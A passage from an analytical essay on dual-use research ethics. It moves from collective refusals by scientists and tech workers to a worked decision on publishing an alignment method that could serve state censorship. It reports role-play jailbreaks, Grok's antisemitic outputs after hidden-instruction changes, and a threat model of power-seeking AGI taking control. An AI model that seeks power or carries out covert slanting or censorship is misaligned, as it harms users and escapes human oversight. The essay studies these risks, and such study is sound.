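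It is less clear who should vote. A vote among everyone able to release the result leaves out people who stopped working on it because they thought it dangerous, so it may favour release. It also leaves out the people the result would affect. Three laboratories might vote two to one to publish a tracking method even though nearly everyone likely to be tracked would oppose publication. It also seems unfair to count the vote of a laboratory that intends to publish whatever the outcome.

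### When deference is a mistake

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history showing how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most others with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imaginary vote among them. Many people who advanced science or exposed wrongdoing also defied the consensus of their time.

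Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the ones who were wrong. They also suggest that a wider electorate, including outsiders, might have voted for the leak. Even if lone action has done good overall, that could be because the curse happened to offset earlier scholars' excessive deference to authority. Modern science rewards people for being first and original, so it may no longer need that correction.

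The last reply is plausible for decisions about publishing a dangerous method, but less so for decisions about exposing what an employer or a ministry is doing. The organisation chooses who has access to its secrets, and is unlikely to choose people who would leak them. Letting more people vote helps, but someone who can choose the voters can often get the answer they want. It seems reasonable to defer to colleagues about releasing a method, but to be much slower to defer to insiders about revealing wrongdoing.

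The curse also applies when any one person can block a release. If ten people each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a beneficial release harmful, somebody blocks it 65% of the time. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution in the same way. People with such a power should hesitate to use it alone, for the same reason that others should hesitate to publish alone. A joint pause in research faces the same danger, because any participant can end it by resuming work.

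### Six joint refusals

| Action | Demand | Leverage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene-splicing pause and Asilomar conference, 1974–75 | Pause some experiments until scientists had assessed the hazards | Few laboratories, and support from the main funder | The pause held, and safety guidelines followed |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Stop making H5N1 more transmissible for 60 days | The leading laboratories took part | The pause lasted a year |
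| Project Maven protest, 2018 | End a drone-footage contract and renounce warfare technology | Scarce engineers, thousands of signatures, some resignations | Google let the contract lapse and made a narrower promise |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | An assurance about autonomous weapons | Refusal to visit, host or work with the university | The university gave the assurance within days |
| Google staff letter, 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | More than 600 signatures | Google signed a classified contract |
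| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | End military uses, restore the old pledge, allow moral refusal | Staff who are hard to replace, and the law on union recognition | No concession on contracts, and a ballot still to come |

### Asilomar and bird flu

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked other researchers to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on conditions for resuming the work. The following year the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders.

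Asilomar's organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then expanding a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and the guidelines did nothing to stop it. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on how to avoid accidents, which nobody wants, but not much evidence about whether they can restrain a state that wants the harmful use.

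The bird flu pause did concern misuse. Two groups had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, and critics feared that others could use the method to start a pandemic. Douglas points out that any of the researchers could have broken the pause at any time, yet it lasted six times as long as planned. The pause stopped new experiments but did not stop the groups' existing findings from spreading, and journals published both disputed papers in full while it was in force. According to Salloch, the US government halted funding for such work in 2014 mainly because of a series of laboratory accidents.

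### Maven and KAIST

In 2018, Google's staff asked the company to promise never to build warfare technology. It promised only to avoid some kinds, in a list it later removed, and the Pentagon found another contractor. But according to Nolan, the protest made Google avoid defence projects for a time.

In April 2018, more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. They said the boycott would last until KAIST's president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. The president quickly said that KAIST had no intention of doing so, and the researchers called off the boycott five days after announcing it.

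The boycott succeeded quickly partly because KAIST had to give up little. The centre stayed open, Hanwha remained its partner, and outsiders had no right to inspect the work. If KAIST had never planned such weapons, the boycott changed only what the university had said in public. That statement still has some value, because the researchers could accuse KAIST of breaking its word if it later developed them.

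### Google's staff in 2026

AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 signers of the 2026 letter were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. The signers wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). One organiser objected that classified work is "by definition opaque", so staff would never learn what their models had done. About a week later, the letter had around a thousand signatures. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so.

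Several things had changed since 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers and the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. Some staff didn't know about the letter because nobody discussed it on internal channels. Other companies had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown that refusing could harm a company. Google also had more to lose because, according to The Next Web, it had a share of a $9 billion cloud contract and had supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel.

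The union drive began in London a week after the deal. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. Other employees had no vote, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The union's announcement does not give the turnout. The members want an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Defense Department and the Israeli military, an independent ethics body, and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (Communication Workers Union, 2026) reports that DeepMind refused voluntary recognition in May but agreed to talks through Acas, a public mediation service.

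By December the ballot of about 1,200 employees had still not taken place. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the union, argues that the company can't easily replace these researchers and that it worries about losing them. This is compatible with Laura Nolan's view that tech workers in general have lost influence. Some organisers want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

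Winning the ballot might not give DeepMind staff a say over military contracts. According to the CAC, the committee that rules on union recognition in Britain, the statutory process covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind argues that staff may not negotiate over which contracts the company accepts. When the company refused voluntary recognition, its spokesperson described the unions' request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google could agree to discuss more, but a union would need other pressure, such as a strike, to force it to. The right to refuse a project may be the easiest demand to win, because it resembles an ordinary working condition and leaves the contract in place.

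### Why some refusals worked

The bird flu and gene-splicing pauses involved a small number of laboratories that could watch one another. Szilard also faced only a handful of groups, so small numbers were not enough by themselves. He was asking competitors to give up a discovery just as they were making it, and he had no funder or government behind him. The physicists of 1940 had both, and their agreement mostly held.

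Scarce skills give researchers leverage only over an organization that can't find those skills elsewhere. Google needed its engineers in 2018, so their protest changed what the company did, but Project Maven continued because the Pentagon did not need Google's engineers in particular. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and worked by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. A small contract can reach that point quickly, but a relationship with the whole Defense Department probably can't unless people the company depends on are ready to leave.

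The successful demands were also narrow. Each was limited to 60 days, one class of experiment, one assurance or the end of one contract. But the 2026 letter asked Google to give up a whole line of business. A narrower demand, such as an enforceable ban on mass surveillance of Americans, might have divided the company's leaders more, though Anthropic's experience suggests the Pentagon would have resisted that too.

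These six cases were chosen partly because they are famous, so they can't show how often joint refusal works. None of them shows researchers stopping a determined state from getting something it wanted. In the clearest successes, the main funder wanted restraint or was willing to accept it.

### Standing review bodies

Protests usually begin when a decision is nearly final. A standing body can examine work earlier, and researchers don't have to organise a new campaign each time.

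Ethics committees are the obvious candidates, but they seldom consider misuse. Douglas adds that research without human subjects typically gets no ethical review, so a group that tests a tracking algorithm on existing footage might never go before a committee. Adding security experts would help only partly. Salloch doubts governments would share secret information about threats with university committees. By March 2018, some German institutions had created special committees for risky research, others had used their existing ones, and some planned to do neither. The evidence of how the committees handled cases was only anecdotal. Salloch would use them to advise researchers who come forward with doubts, and would leave the most dangerous fields to the law.

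Conference reviewers see far more AI research than ethics committees do, and can ask for changes as well as impact statements. But they see it late, often after the authors have posted the paper online. Authors can also submit a rejected paper to other conferences, and only one has to be lenient enough to accept it. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Conferences could reduce the problem by agreeing on common standards. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought might help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen for papers that were especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on them.

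The specialist agency that Douglas suggests to assess uses of research could advise editors and policymakers as well as scientists. It could also help with the curse by putting laboratories in touch if it knew they had the same result. The main danger is that it would collect early news of every discovery a government might want. A researcher worried about a powerful actor would need an agency that no single government ran or paid for, with strict rules about who could see its files.

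*Dial E* calls for binding vetoes instead of advice. The vetoes would apply to the transfer and deployment of research, not to inquiry or publication. Credible military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law could trigger them. People from the communities under surveillance would have the same voting power as technical experts. Universities could write the vetoes into contracts, and funders could write them into grants. In the paper's model of six organisations handling a project, a veto raises the enforceable share of responsibility from 13% to 100%, but the 100% figure is an assumption.

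A veto of this kind could stop a university from adapting its tracking algorithm for a security ministry, but the ministry could still use the published paper. A trigger as broad as "military integration" could also block help for Ukraine's air defences. If several bodies each held a veto, good projects would face the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because one body's mistaken objection would be enough to block them. A single mixed panel that decided by majority, with a right of appeal, would avoid most of that problem.

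## A worked decision: publishing an alignment method that could serve censorship

Most researchers have no review panel to consult, so they have to make these decisions alone. Suppose a university researcher has found a cheap way to make a language model follow its operator's rules. The operator writes a page of rules, and the method trains the model on them overnight with a single graphics card. The model then follows them even when a user disguises a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. The researcher hopes that small companies will use the method to stop their chatbots from explaining how to make weapons or encouraging self-harm. A colleague points out that a government could also write the rules and use the method for censorship.

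### Why the same method blocks weapons advice and political criticism

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system behave as its designers or operators intend, whatever their aims. The researcher's method works the same way whether the forbidden topic is nerve gas or a massacre that a government wants people to forget.

Some existing tools are just as flexible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a free, downloadable model that takes a written policy and a piece of text, and checks whether the text breaks the policy. Operators can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. One of OpenAI's examples is using it to find posts about cheating on a gaming forum, but an operator could also write a policy against criticising the president.

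Other developers build both kinds of rule into one product. In September 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a retrained version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, Huawei said the new model was nearly 100% successful at blocking common harms, including toxic speech, incitement to crime and "politically sensitive content". The retraining reduced the model's general performance by less than 1%. But the success rate fell to 40% when users disguised their requests, for example through role-play, a weakness the researcher's method would fix.

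Operators can control the two kinds of refusal separately. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed a Chinese model's political refusals while keeping its refusals of dangerous requests. Their technique can also add refusals.

### Ball and Hackemann's evidence

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. They distinguish censorship, which keeps information from people, from manipulation, which distorts what people learn, often without their noticing. Developers shape a model at three stages, and Ball and Hackemann describe how each could be used for censorship or manipulation.

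| Stage | Intended use | Use by a censor or manipulator | What it requires | Depth of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | Remove private details and adult websites | Remove banned events and opinions | Control of the original training and enormous computing power | Fundamental, because the model never learns the material |
| Training on preferences or written principles | Reward helpful and harmless answers | Reward official views and penalise criticism | The model's weights and moderate to high computing power | Lasting, though further training can undo it |
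| Controls while the model is running | Give hidden instructions and block dangerous answers | Slant answers or block political ones | Control of the running system, often at little cost | Superficial, and easy to change |

News reports cited by Ball and Hackemann describe all three in China. Companies filter their training data with lists of forbidden keywords. The regulator reportedly requires them to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched a Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

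In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions. The least restrictive Chinese model came out before China's 2023 rules on generative AI took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove it.

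Ball and Hackemann's main example outside China is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Grok also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to those instructions. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

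Changing Grok took a few lines of ordinary English, so the incident is poor evidence that alignment research helps manipulators much. But Grok's praise of Hitler alerted the public that something had changed. An operator with a more reliable method could slant a chatbot without such accidents, and fewer people would notice. The Chinese evidence is more relevant to the researcher's problem, since companies there use the same kinds of technique that alignment researchers publish. But it doesn't show how much worse those companies would have done without the publications.

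### Two criteria for misuse, and some objections

Every alignment method suppresses some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

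A rule against bomb-making instructions passes both tests. A rule against criticising the ruling party fails the first, and a company owner who secretly slants answers about an election fails the second. The second test is vaguer. A shop whose chatbot never recommends a competitor also serves a private interest that customers can't see, but few people would call that an abuse of alignment. Ball and Hackemann accept that some cases are unclear, such as the line between free speech and hate speech, which societies draw in different places.

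One objection to Ball and Hackemann's argument is that it doesn't go far enough, and that alignment research should stop. On this view, nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content, so perhaps adults should be free to ask a chatbot for what they want. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's rules, would then protect freedom much as virtual private networks help people avoid internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann reply that criminals and terrorists would benefit from models without safeguards, and they cite reports of suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots. They think alignment will matter even more as AI systems act with less supervision.

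Others think the danger is exaggerated, because a government can simply ban foreign chatbots and because laws in democracies protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann answer that such laws need states that are willing and able to enforce them, and that many countries have no such laws. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech might even protect a company that manipulates its own model. Ball and Hackemann don't address bans, but a ban deprives the country's businesses and schools of a useful tool, while a reliably censored chatbot lets the government keep the tool and still control what people read.

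### The trade-off between misuse and takeover

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine a larger version of the problem involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a hypothetical future AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. If an AGI's goals differ from those its designers intended, it might take control from humanity, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. If its goals match those of its designers or users, those people may gain enough power to dominate everyone else. Better alignment may therefore make a takeover by AI less likely and a takeover by people more likely.

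Critics dispute the first half of this argument in two ways. Some say most goals don't require extreme power, and seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these would be small for a vastly superior system, and that more power keeps helping with an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure. Other critics expect AGI to act on a collection of habits learned in training instead of pursuing one goal consistently. The reply is that AGI would still need to be able to plan, and that habits which succeed in training may include seeking power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the takeover argument credible but not yet established.

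Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also weaken the second half. The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that fully aligned AGI by definition does whatever its operators want, so it must be open to misuse. They point out that designers could in principle align a system with the interests of everyone who matters morally, leaving nobody outside the group to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power, yet not controllable enough to carry out a dictator's long-term plans.

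The trade-off doesn't hold by definition, but they think it probably holds in practice, because many current techniques let whoever controls a model give it new goals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its own method, training a model on written principles, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend measures that could reduce both risks, such as independent risk assessments, clearer liability and less racing between developers. They don't conclude that researchers should abandon alignment, but they want technical papers on it to include a short assessment of dual-use risks. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a system's designers as well as its users.

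They also favour research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when users try to trick it, because such research doesn't determine what that behaviour is. This is poor advice when the concern is censorship, because a model that nobody can trick enforces a government's rules more effectively. Someone who uses role-play to get a forbidden answer out of DeepSeek-R1-Safe relies on a weakness that robustness research tries to remove.

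### Critch's demand for a social model

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no area of technical AI research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity. For example, an obedient AI can help its user build a dangerous one. Researchers therefore need a social model, an explicit account of who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them.

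A commenter replied that increasing obedience could be worthwhile even without such a model, because more obedience helps on average if AI is much more likely to destroy the world through goals that are hard to specify than through obeying the wrong people. The argument is reasonable, but it already depends on a judgement about who will control AI and how they will behave. It also applies better to research on controlling superhuman systems than to a method for keeping chatbots to a list of rules.

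Withholding the method can also do harm, because companies will go on selling chatbots with worse safeguards. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, an essay that compares research to unlocking technologies in a game, rejects both doing nothing and never holding back. It recommends predicting what a result would make possible a few steps later, and sometimes dropping a project that looks harmless by itself.

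### The likely users

The researcher can now start by listing who would use the method. Small companies want better safeguards and can't afford a safety team. Chinese law requires developers to block political content, so they have a strong motive to use the method, but they also have their own engineers and tools.

One such tool is Qwen3Guard, a free filter from Alibaba that covers both weapons instructions and "Politically Sensitive Topics". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines the political category as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, history or public figures. That sounds fairly narrow, but when Chu, Wang and Huang (*TWGuard*, 2026) tested the filter's strict setting on messages from Taiwan, 18 of the 21 false alarms were political. One was a request for a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

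Chu and colleagues also retrained a different filter, Meta's Llama Guard, on about 16,000 local examples, using one graphics card. The share of unsafe messages it caught rose from 56% to 94%, and false alarms fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. They did this to serve Taiwanese users better, but a ministry with a few engineers could adapt a filter to its own rules with equally modest hardware. Such a ministry probably lacks a way to stop people from disguising their questions, and the researcher's method would supply one.

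### Two states with invented numbers

The timing model used earlier for the tracking algorithm compares how far publication brings forward the good and bad uses. Suppose the alignment method would do 10 units of good a year, and another group would publish something equivalent a year later. That delay is a guess, but the field is small enough for one paper to make a difference. *Some background* counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML in 2022.

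State A is large and already has similar tools. It would do 40 units of harm a year with the method, but its engineers would match the method within a month even without the paper. State B is smaller and would do 15 units of harm a year with the method. It depends on published work, so without the paper it would have to wait the full year.

The researcher could also offer controlled access by running the method on a university server for approved developers. Suppose this delivers 60% of the good, while leaks and imitation give each state a fifth of the head start it would get from full publication.

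| Decision | Only State A would misuse it | Only State B would misuse it | Both would |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish everything | 10 − 3.3 = +6.7 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 18.3 = −8.3 |
| Controlled access | 6 − 0.7 = +5.3 | 6 − 3 = +3 | 6 − 3.7 = +2.3 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

State A would do far more harm with the method each year, but publication matters less there because it brings that harm forward by only a month. If State A is the only likely censor, the researcher should publish. If there is even one State B, controlled access is better. China's existing tools are not enough to justify publication, because people in other countries can read the paper too. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of governments intervening in AI models, or trying to build politically aligned ones, in Vietnam, Belarus and Iran, among other places.

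### Facts that would reverse the answer

The result for State A depends on how far behind it is. Full publication beats controlled access only if State A would match the method within about six weeks, and beats withholding only if it would do so within three months. A state may have an excellent filter and still lack this improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Safe's 40% success rate against disguised requests suggests China had a real gap in September 2025. The researcher should look for newer tests before assuming it has closed.

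A rival group's plans could also reverse the answer for State A. If the rival were going to publish in a month, publishing now would give good users the method only a month sooner, a benefit of 0.8 units. State A would still gain its month, which would cause 3.3 units of harm, so the researcher should wait.

The harm in State B depends largely on what the government would do without the method. If it would otherwise block political questions with a crude keyword list, the method might add little harm. If the added harm is below 5 units a year, full publication becomes the best choice. If the government would otherwise ban all chatbots, a censored one might leave people better informed about medicine or farming, though it would also give the government a persuasive way to spread its views.

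Someone who worries mainly about AI takeover might say that 10 units is far too low for the good the method does. If State B is the only likely censor, full publication becomes the best choice once the good exceeds 30 units a year. But the researcher would need evidence that the method can restrain a system with dangerous goals of its own, and better refusals from a chatbot don't show this.

Controlled access also has to limit leaks. If they gave State B more than 40% of the head start, withholding the method would be better than running the service.

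### Release and conditions

The researcher can foresee the censorship and would supply a means for it, so most tests of complicity require a justification for publishing, even though officials would make the final choice. That justification is weak if controlled access would provide most of the benefit with much less harm. Unless the researcher can show that no State B exists, the sensible choice is to run the method on a server and publish only the test results.

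Releasing a downloadable filter trained only on weapons and self-harm would be a weaker compromise than it might look. Chu and colleagues' retraining suggests that a ministry could adapt the filter to political topics with little effort, perhaps without losing its resistance to disguised requests.

The paper on the test results should name the likely misusers and explain why it omits the method. ICML lets authors use one standard sentence when the effects of their work are well established, but Ball and Hackemann object that this encourages superficial answers.

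Because a ministry could apply through a respectable company, the researcher should check the rules that customers want to enforce as well as their identities. The contract could set four conditions:

1. The server applies only rules that the researcher has approved, and the researcher publishes them.
2. No rule may block information or opinions that international human rights law protects.
3. The chatbot tells users when a rule has blocked an answer.
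4. The researcher may test the chatbot at any time and suspend the service.

Publishing the rules and telling users about refusals address Ball and Hackemann's concern about decisions that users can't see. People will argue about the second condition. For example, a German company might ask for a rule against Holocaust denial, which is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. Allowing a narrow rule of this kind seems reasonable if people can challenge the underlying law in an independent court. A ban on "harming the nation's image", as in China's rules for generative AI, is far too broad to qualify.

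### Triggers for suspending or ending access

The researcher also needs to decide in advance what would end the arrangement. Outsiders can test a chatbot without the operator's help. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, describes an audit that put 646 politically sensitive topics to a DeepSeek model. It helps to add less sensitive questions, as Pan and Xu did, because a chatbot that refuses everything may just have a bad filter, while one that refuses only the sensitive questions probably has political rules. The tests should also check for false and incomplete answers. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

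| What happens | What the researcher does |
| --- | --- |
| A chatbot refuses more than 10% of sensitive political questions but few of the others | Suspend the customer until it explains the difference |
| A customer refuses testing or insists on having its own copy | End the contract |
| A government orders the university to apply secret rules | Close the service |
| Another group openly publishes an equivalent method | Publish, since secrecy no longer keeps it from State B |

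The 10% threshold is a judgement, but it is well above the 2.8% that Pan and Xu found for the most restrictive non-Chinese model. The researcher should run the tests every few months, because an operator can add political rules long after the contract begins.
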